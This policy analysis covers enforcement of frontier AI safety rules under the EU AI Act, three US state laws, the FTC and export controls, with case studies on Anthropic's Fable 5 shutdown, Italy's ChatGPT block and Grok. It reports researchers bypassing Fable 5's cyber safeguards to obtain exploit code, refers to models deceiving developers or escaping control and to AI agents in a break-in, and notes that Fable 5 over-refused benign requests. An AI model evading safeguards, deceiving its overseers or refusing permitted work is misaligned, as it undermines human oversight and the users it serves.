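It recommends clearer definitions and an incentive to report. The AI Office could announce that it will treat companies that disclose all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will monitor them instead of punishing them. Aviation has a stronger version of this that protects people from sanctions when they report a mistake. The approach makes sense when the regulator can't find most incidents by itself, but it should not protect a company that keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it.

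The dispute matters less for information requests than for fines. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in Europe, so the AI Office can ask how they test, secure and monitor those, and it will learn a good deal about each company's general practices from the answers. A company might still refuse to discuss an unreleased model, arguing that the Commission doesn't need the information to assess compliance. The Commission would then have to decide whether to risk having a court reject its broad reading of the Act.

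### Can the AI Office do the work?

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The safety unit's size is roughly consistent with the figure of 36 for the evaluation unit in August. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

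Forty specialists can carefully read the answers of a few frontier developers, but this would be much harder while they were also evaluating one model in depth, handling paperwork from more than 30 companies and preparing for a court case. The EU has also given the Office other work, such as supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

The Office gets some help from the Scientific Panel, which met on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. But most of the panel's members work in academia and advise the Commission alongside their main jobs. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on the models. These channels may be especially useful, since an employee who knows about a hidden problem can save an inspector months of searching.

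The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests how quickly it might act against AI developers. The act's duties began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The team responsible for that law was larger than the one for AI and had years of experience in competition cases. A fine on an AI developer before late 2027 would therefore be unusually fast.

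The Commission also faces political pressure from Washington. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported. Most frontier developers are American, and if they believe fear of tariffs will hold the Commission back, the chance of punishment in Becker's formula falls even before the Commission opens its first case.

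### Has anything changed at the developers?

The clearest result so far is that companies have answered the Commission's questions. The Commission had written to some of them because they had ignored informal questions, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. But replying doesn't mean a company has changed its safety practices, and nobody outside the Commission can tell how complete the replies were.

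OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in is a better candidate, because a new disclosure does count. The legal duty to report may well have prompted it. But OpenAI reported the incident before the Commission could fine anyone, and it also told the public, so it had less reason to hide the incident from the Commission.

The Commission's access to Anthropic's Mythos model may be another success. By May 2026 the Commission had met the company four or five times without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Anthropic agreed in June, about two months before the Commission could fine it for refusing, so the approaching deadline may have helped. But UK AISI, which has no legal powers, had already tested the model by then. Its expertise and its relationship with Anthropic seem to have mattered more than the prospect of a fine.

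No public evidence links a new safeguard, a delayed release or tighter security to the powers that took effect on 2 August. Some changes may have gone unnoticed, because a manager who has to describe a missing safeguard to an official who can fine the company has a good reason to add it before replying. But the Commission hasn't named the companies that received the August requests, so outsiders can't compare their practices before and after the requests with those of other companies.

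## What can American states and the Federal Trade Commission enforce?

Three American states have passed laws that hold frontier developers to their own safety promises, though no state can demand to test a model, as the AI Office can. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading business conduct across the economy, may also be able to hold developers to their safety promises under a much older law.

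### How a promise becomes a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of models used only internally. A developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless that statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

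Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons before the model is released. If the company skips the test, California's attorney general can sue it under SB 53, whereas without the law it would risk only embarrassment. The state has to show only that the company made the promise and broke it, not that the model was dangerous or even that the test was useful. This suits an office that has many lawyers and probably few people who could judge a bioweapons test. The arrangement is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no public authority has to approve the company's rules before they become binding.

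SB 53 also requires large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and an explanation of how far outsiders took part. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

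SB 53 also requires the developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. SB 53 plainly covers unreleased models, while the EU's authority over them is open to dispute.

### Three similar laws

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. The table is based on the text of California's SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

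| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk summaries with new models; report on internal use | Same, plus register every two years and share the cost of oversight | Same as New York, but register yearly; framework and yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 |
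| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle critical risks | None in the Act | Staff who handle critical risks |
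| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services writes rules and handles registration | Attorney general; the state's emergency management agency handles registration |

The final text of Illinois's law postpones only the framework and the audit to 2028. The Daily Herald, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs, reported that legislators had postponed the law from 2027 to 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date for the Act as a whole.

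Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties as large ones, such as reporting incidents, but only large developers face the multimillion-dollar penalties. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell could therefore train a very powerful model without facing those penalties.

The reporting deadlines matter less than they seem to, because few events count as critical safety incidents. In all three states, the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once the risk has materialized. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

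The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, as far as is known, and did far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents' behaviour fell into the deception category, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. Late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some types of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California Legislature analysis.

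The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees, such as engineers on other teams, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A protected employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that speaking up contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

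These protections matter because attorneys general start with little information. Outsiders can rarely tell from a system card that a developer never ran a test it had promised, but the broken promise is easy to prove once someone has the developer's internal emails.

New York's advantage is its new office, which developers fund. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask better questions as it learns about the companies. This fits Schuett and colleagues' advice to build expertise first and make rules more specific later.

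### A developer can still lower the bar

None of these laws sets a minimum standard for a framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company can publish a framework, follow it completely and still be unsafe. The laws require a company to describe its thresholds but don't set a limit on acceptable risk.

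A company can also change the promises in its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. On one reading, it could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. A state could argue that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it, but the laws don't settle this. Requiring companies to publish changes 30 days in advance would remove the problem.

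The companies also have a new reason to promise less. When a framework was only a public statement, an ambitious promise carried little risk and looked good. If breaking the promise can lead to a lawsuit, the company's lawyers will want "may consider" wherever the safety team wrote "will". Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such wording before the laws took effect, so the laws encourage a vagueness that already existed.

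A developer can avoid some of the legal risk by keeping its voluntary safety policy separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The duty to comply then applies to the compliance framework, but the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer claims about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could therefore openly weaken its voluntary policy, but it couldn't claim to be following the old version still.

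Even so, the laws make it harder to abandon a promise quietly. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. Under the law, a large developer now can't simply withdraw its framework, and if it weakens the framework, it has to give a public reason that employees, customers and journalists can judge.

### What the penalties amount to

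A large frontier developer has by definition earned more than $500 million in the previous year, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is always less than 0.2% of that revenue. The imaginary developer in the earlier examples, which earns $100 million a day, would earn $1 million in about 14 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to about $1.1 billion.

If delaying a release costs this developer 30% of its revenue, or $30 million a day, a $1 million penalty costs less than any delay longer than 48 minutes, even if the company is certain the state will catch it.

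One episode can involve several violations. If the company broke its framework, misled the public about it and failed to report an incident, California could seek $3 million. New York and Illinois could each seek $7 million if a court counted the second and third violations as "subsequent" ones. The total of $17 million is still less than 14 hours of delay would cost the company.

Late amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York made the same tenfold cut to its own maximums, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Supporters of the laws lost less than it might seem, because even a $10 million penalty would have offset only eight hours of delay. A penalty that rose with revenue, like the EU's, would have made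 much more difference.

The fine for failing to register is even smaller. New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without registering, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, which the hypothetical developer earns in less than a second.

Besides the penalty, a lawsuit might force a company's executives to testify and reveal its internal messages in court. A finding that the company had lied about safety might also put off business customers. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general may be able to ask for a court order under general consumer law.

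As with OSHA's small penalties, the main benefit is likely to be in cheap precautions, such as record-keeping, prompt reporting and routine tests.

### Auditors and verifiers

Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York dropped audits from the final version of its RAISE Act (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

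From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor with experience in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

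Outside audits could make enforcement much easier. If an auditor reports that a company skipped a promised test, the attorney general has most of what a case needs. The White House Accord also promises outside auditors, but the companies don't have to publish what those auditors find.

The Illinois auditor checks only whether the company has done what the law and the company's own framework require. ARI calls this compliance assurance and distinguishes it from adequacy assurance, which asks whether the framework is good enough. ARI would leave judgments of adequacy to the government alone, because they are decisions about how much risk the public should bear. No Illinois official is responsible for making these judgments, so a company with a weak framework could get a perfect audit.

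California has started to regulate AI auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of them by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. The state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company next year has a reason to be lenient, and the general rule against conflicts of interest may not catch someone who keeps that hope private.

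California's other new law, SB 813, covers organisations that assess the risks of AI systems and models. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state must arrange by January 2028 to select and oversee independent verification organisations with proven expertise. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary.

To encourage developers to take part, the first version would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care if the model injured someone, unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, with good reason, since a lenient certifier could have protected a careless company from its victims' claims. But without it, a developer gets little from certification beyond a better reputation.

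METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is for a verifier to be independent. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website. It also relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. This doesn't mean that its findings were wrong, and few nonprofits could have paid for the access themselves. A public fund, or a law requiring developers to give accredited verifiers free access, would make verifiers less dependent on a company's goodwill.

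Illinois audits begin in January 2028, a year before California's deadline for setting up its register of auditors. The first auditors will be developing their methods on some of the world's most complicated companies, with no licensing body to check them.

### Complaints and investigations so far

The first well-known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of when the law took effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra protections against the model deceiving OpenAI or sabotaging its work.

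OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if a model had both hacking ability and the ability to act on its own for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked the second. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

If the disagreement had gone to court, a judge would have had to interpret a framework that OpenAI itself wrote. The law's good-faith exception protects statements, not failures to follow the framework, so it wouldn't have settled the case. But a company can always defend its own reading of an unclear sentence, and an attorney general will hesitate to spend years on a case worth $1 million.

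In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws. This protects companies from many weak claims, but it also means that the promise goes unenforced if the attorney general declines to act.

Press reports in November mentioned further state investigations. States usually keep such investigations confidential until they sue or settle, so it is hard to attribute any change in a company's conduct to an investigation. Attorneys general can also use laws unrelated to AI, as California's and Delaware's did when they obtained commitments from OpenAI over its restructuring.

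From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both will leave out names, but the numbers could still be revealing, especially if the office received no incident reports for a year in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

### The FTC and misleading promises

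On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A case about broken safety promises would probably rest on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Since the late 1990s, it has brought deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A safety framework is similar to a privacy policy because the company writes it, publishes it and hopes people will trust it.

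The easiest case would involve a customer who relied on the promise, such as a hospital that chose a model because the developer claimed to have tested it in a particular way. A promise to contain agents during internal tests would be harder to enforce, since customers may never have considered it. The law against deception protects buyers, but the victims of a serious AI accident may have bought nothing. The FTC could instead call the conduct unfair, but it would then have to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh.

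The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. Instead, it usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The penalty was about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, three times the maximum percentage the EU can fine an AI developer. But seven years passed between the order and the penalty, and a frontier developer might replace its models many times in that time.

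Section 5 doesn't require a developer to promise anything, so a company worried about the FTC can say less about safety. The state laws remove this option by requiring every large developer to publish a framework. Once the framework is public, the FTC could in principle act on a misleading claim in it, even if the state that required it did nothing.

### One federal rule or several state ones?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Days later, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review noted. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

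An executive order can't repeal a state law. To displace one, Congress has to pass a statute that overrides it (preemption), or a court has to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. ARI's proposal, published after Illinois acted, describes Congress as weighing many competing measures. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also each published a plan for federal legislation.

The administration wants one national law to replace what Pozza, Scott and White, of the law firm Wiley, call "a fragmented patchwork of state laws". On this view, a company that must satisfy many legislatures will spend on lawyers money that it could have spent on safety. A single rule would also treat competitors alike wherever they operate, so each would be more willing to accept a delay. The federal government also has knowledge that states lack, particularly about weapons.

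The patchwork argument is a good one against fifty different laws, but it is weaker here because these three share a threshold, a definition of catastrophic risk and a list of subjects that a framework must cover. A developer can meet the incident deadlines in all three states by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The argument will get stronger if more states pass laws and no longer copy one another's provisions.

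State legislators have already planned for a federal rule. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole Act, but only if those rules include equivalent independent audits. California and Illinois also keep rules uniform within the state by forbidding their cities to regulate frontier developers' safety.

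ARI would make the federal standard a floor. Developers that met it would satisfy any state requirement that was no stricter, but states could still demand more. Developers would still have a reason to improve, because a state could respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it. But they would lose some of the certainty that makes a federal law attractive to them.

The content of the federal rule would matter much more if states could not go beyond it. A strong rule, with a regulator able to judge whether frameworks are adequate, could do far more than three attorneys general with $1 million penalties. But if the rule were weak, it would protect developers from stricter state laws. For example, if Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, it could cancel the Illinois audits before they begin.

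## What happens when a government cuts off a developer's market?

American states can fine a developer for breaking its own safety promises. In June 2026 the federal government went much further by making Anthropic withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. Anthropic objected publicly but changed its safeguards, and both models were back in use within three weeks. The case is the best evidence so far that a government can make a frontier developer change its safety practices quickly, though it is much less clear whether the change made anyone safer.

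### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that wanted to find weaknesses in computer systems before attackers did. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

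The government heard about their report, and on Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

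| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce Department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Those requests seem to have come before the letter. If so, officials started with persuasion, as responsive regulation recommends, and then jumped almost to the top of the pyramid.

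The formal demand was about who could use the models, while the demand for better safeguards came up in talks. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns, but that it was unclear what this had involved. An outsider could check whether foreigners still had access, but only the government could say whether its concerns had been resolved.

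### What Anthropic changed

The main change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests from people writing or debugging ordinary software. Many users had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much, because Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block some probably innocent requests.

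Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- Anthropic will tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test its repairs.
- Officials will see its reports on threats before the public does.
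- It will provide computing power and staff for joint research.

Government testers had been working with Anthropic for nearly two years, and the company describes these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so they can't all be attributed to the order. Anthropic also set up a round-the-clock team to watch the main channels for reporting bypasses. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, which it could do with another letter.

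Anthropic probably wouldn't have introduced the classifier in June without the order. It might have responded to Amazon's report anyway, since it voluntarily repaired its safeguards after government testers found weaknesses in 2025. But it considered this bypass minor, and the repair annoys paying customers. A company with that view would normally take its time or do nothing. The order is therefore more strongly linked to a change in conduct than anything the EU has done so far under its AI Act.

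The order worked quickly because a shutdown costs more every day and ends only when the government is satisfied, whereas a fine is a fixed sum that may come years later. The lost revenue may not have been enormous. The EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days of revenue, so losing two models for 18 days would cost more only if they brought in over 60% of the company's sales. But Anthropic didn't know how long the shutdown would last. It had also just filed confidentially to go public, and Bove points out that the listing could suffer if the government might turn off the company's models whenever it saw fit.

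It is hard to tell whether the changes have lasted. Anthropic said in June that it would keep adjusting the classifier to reduce false alarms, so that version was never meant to be permanent. Anthropic seems to have done somewhat better at keeping its promises to share information. It told the government about the late September incidents before officials demanded disclosure. Strictly, though, it had promised to report bypasses and misuse, and these incidents came from its own testing.

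### Did the risk fall?

The government feared that a hostile user could get help from Fable 5 that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5 users, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and someone had bypassed part of them within days. Officials couldn't know how much further the method would go or who else had found it. If another government had used it to break into a power grid, a repair two weeks later would have come too late to prevent the attack.

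Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities in the report were minor and already known. It gave the same tasks to other models, and less capable ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. If that is right, attackers could still do all of this without Fable 5. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research and disputed that it was a bypass.

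These tests are good evidence about the particular results in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the method, which might have produced something worse if someone else had used it. Anthropic also chose the comparison, and the government's evidence, as far as is known, has stayed private. The only official opinion available comes through Anthropic, which reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't check this. If this is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

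Under the repair, Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 may be more cautious in practice, but by Anthropic's own account the attacker hasn't lost much. The 99% figure also covers only one technique. Anthropic expects people to find others, probably including, eventually, a universal bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

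The shutdown also set back security work, because organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their systems lost it for two weeks or more. According to Bove, more than 100 companies and federal agencies were the first to get it back. That group was smaller than the roughly 200 firms that Wingrove and Metz count as having had access to Mythos earlier in June.

Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, according to a single-source report that Hoefer mentions. Anthropic says that nobody raised this concern with it. If this was the officials' real reason for acting, a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique did not address it.

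On the public evidence, the new classifier probably reduced risk only slightly. Giving government testers earlier access could help more, since they might find a serious flaw before release. But testers including the US government and UK AISI had already spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found something within days.

### Was the order legal?

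Export controls normally work through published lists of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to send abroad. The Commerce Department can also notify a single company that it needs a licence for something, using an "is-informed" letter. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export too, which is how the order applied to Anthropic's own staff.

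The department relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mondaq's article raises several doubts about the letter's legal basis. The regulation is about particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. A person who uses Fable 5 online receives its answers, not a copy of the model, and the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export. Companies have relied on those opinions since. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators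 thought it had none.

The government has a reasonable reply to part of this. Attack code reaches the user wherever the model is hosted, and Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that, under a narrower reading of the letter, the department would be controlling dangerous output rather than models in general. They also accept that the concern about foreign intelligence services had some basis in fact, given what the models could reportedly do. That concern might justify controlling access from China or Russia, but it doesn't explain well why Canadians were shut out.

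Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, so a court may never decide whether the department had the power to impose them. That uncertainty doesn't help developers much, because a company that received a similar letter would almost certainly obey it first and argue later, as Anthropic did.

The department's next large export rule took effect on 19 November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it covers advanced chips and remote access to computing power, and it removes a January 2025 control on model weights that the administration had said it wouldn't enforce. A developer that wants to know when a model becomes dangerous enough to need an export licence still has little information beyond press accounts of the letters to Anthropic.

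### No standard, no notice and no hearing

Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers could release hardly anything, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

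Hoefer objects that when an agency acts case by case, each decision becomes a precedent, and the precedents can start to work as a rule before anyone has debated it. In normal rulemaking, the agency publishes a draft and people can comment on it. He thinks this problem is common when a technology develops quickly, and doesn't blame this administration in particular.

Customers also had no warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool that might pass requests to a controlled model, including software that automatically switches to the newest model.

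The best defence of the order is that officials needed to act quickly, since a working bypass can spread in an afternoon and public consultation takes months. Few people object when a health inspector closes a restaurant before the owner has had a hearing. Urgency can justify holding the hearing afterwards, but it doesn't justify having no procedure for one. Officials also had a reason not to describe their concern publicly, because the details might have helped attackers. But neither argument explains why Anthropic got only verbal evidence at first. It was the only company that could repair the flaw, and it needed to know exactly what the flaw was.

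Writing a published standard would be harder than holding a hearing, because the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could get hold of it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The scale looks sensible, and the companies writing it are well placed to design the measurements, but they would all lose money in a shutdown, so the government should decide what score justifies taking a model off the market.

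### Did the voluntary framework become a licence?

On 26 June, the day the Commerce Department partly relented, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at the administration's request and called it a short-term step. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale on 9 July.

OpenAI had received no order, but it had just seen its main competitor lose two models. The export controls seem to have influenced OpenAI much as a fine on one paper mill influenced neighbouring mills. The benefit of the 13-day delay depends on what the chosen partners and the government did during that time, which is not public.

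Critics call the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 a licence, though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. They can cite Lutnick, who wrote when he lifted the export controls that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Wingrove and Metz likewise write that the government approved OpenAI's first partners. If officials can approve a model and shut down one they haven't approved, a developer needs their permission in practice.

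The argument against calling this a licence is that no law requires a developer to ask for permission. The order named two models from one company and lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a request that it was free to refuse. The two sides disagree about what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, and no leading developer is known to have refused such a request since. Refusing would have been risky while Fable 5 was offline. "Licence" seems a fair description for the American models with the strongest hacking abilities in the summer of 2026. It fits less well for weaker models, and hardly at all for a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

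A real licence would be better for developers in some respects, because it would come with criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. It might also protect a company that had followed the procedure. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before the launch but still faced a shutdown three days after the release. By the logic of Scholz's model, that gives other developers less reason to cooperate.

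### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Three years earlier, Italy had imposed a restriction with much clearer demands. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The Garante objected that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no proper legal ground for training on it, and did nothing to keep young children from using ChatGPT.

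Less than two weeks later, the authority published its requirements for OpenAI, most of them due by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had publicly explained how it used personal data in training and given Europeans, including those who didn't use ChatGPT, a form for objecting to this. It had also given users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of its training data. Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

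An outsider could check nearly all of this by opening the website, but could not check the Commerce Department's concerns about Fable 5 that way. Some changes were weak, since a child can click a button that says "I am over 18". OpenAI might have introduced the new setting anyway, because business customers wanted more control over their data. But the Italian notices and the age question appeared within weeks of the order and matched its demands point by point, so it is reasonable to credit the authority with them.

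The later fine achieved much less than the block, which had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within four weeks. In December 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's return, the authority announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, three years after the block.

Italy could do this partly because it was enforcing a law that already applied across the EU, so OpenAI had good reason to settle before other countries' authorities copied the order. A small country enforcing a rule of its own might have lost access to the product.

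### Several countries and Grok

In January 2026, several governments acted against Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X had been asking it to undress people in photographs, and it had produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines followed. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, as did California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission later that month.

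X first limited image generation in replies on its network to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. The three Asian governments restored access between late January and early February, after receiving assurances from the company.

The bans were not the only cause of these changes. X had started restricting the feature before the first ban, and regulators, advertisers and newspapers in its largest markets were putting pressure on it at the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia probably mattered less to X's revenue than Britain or California, but their bans showed other governments that they could block Grok without much difficulty.

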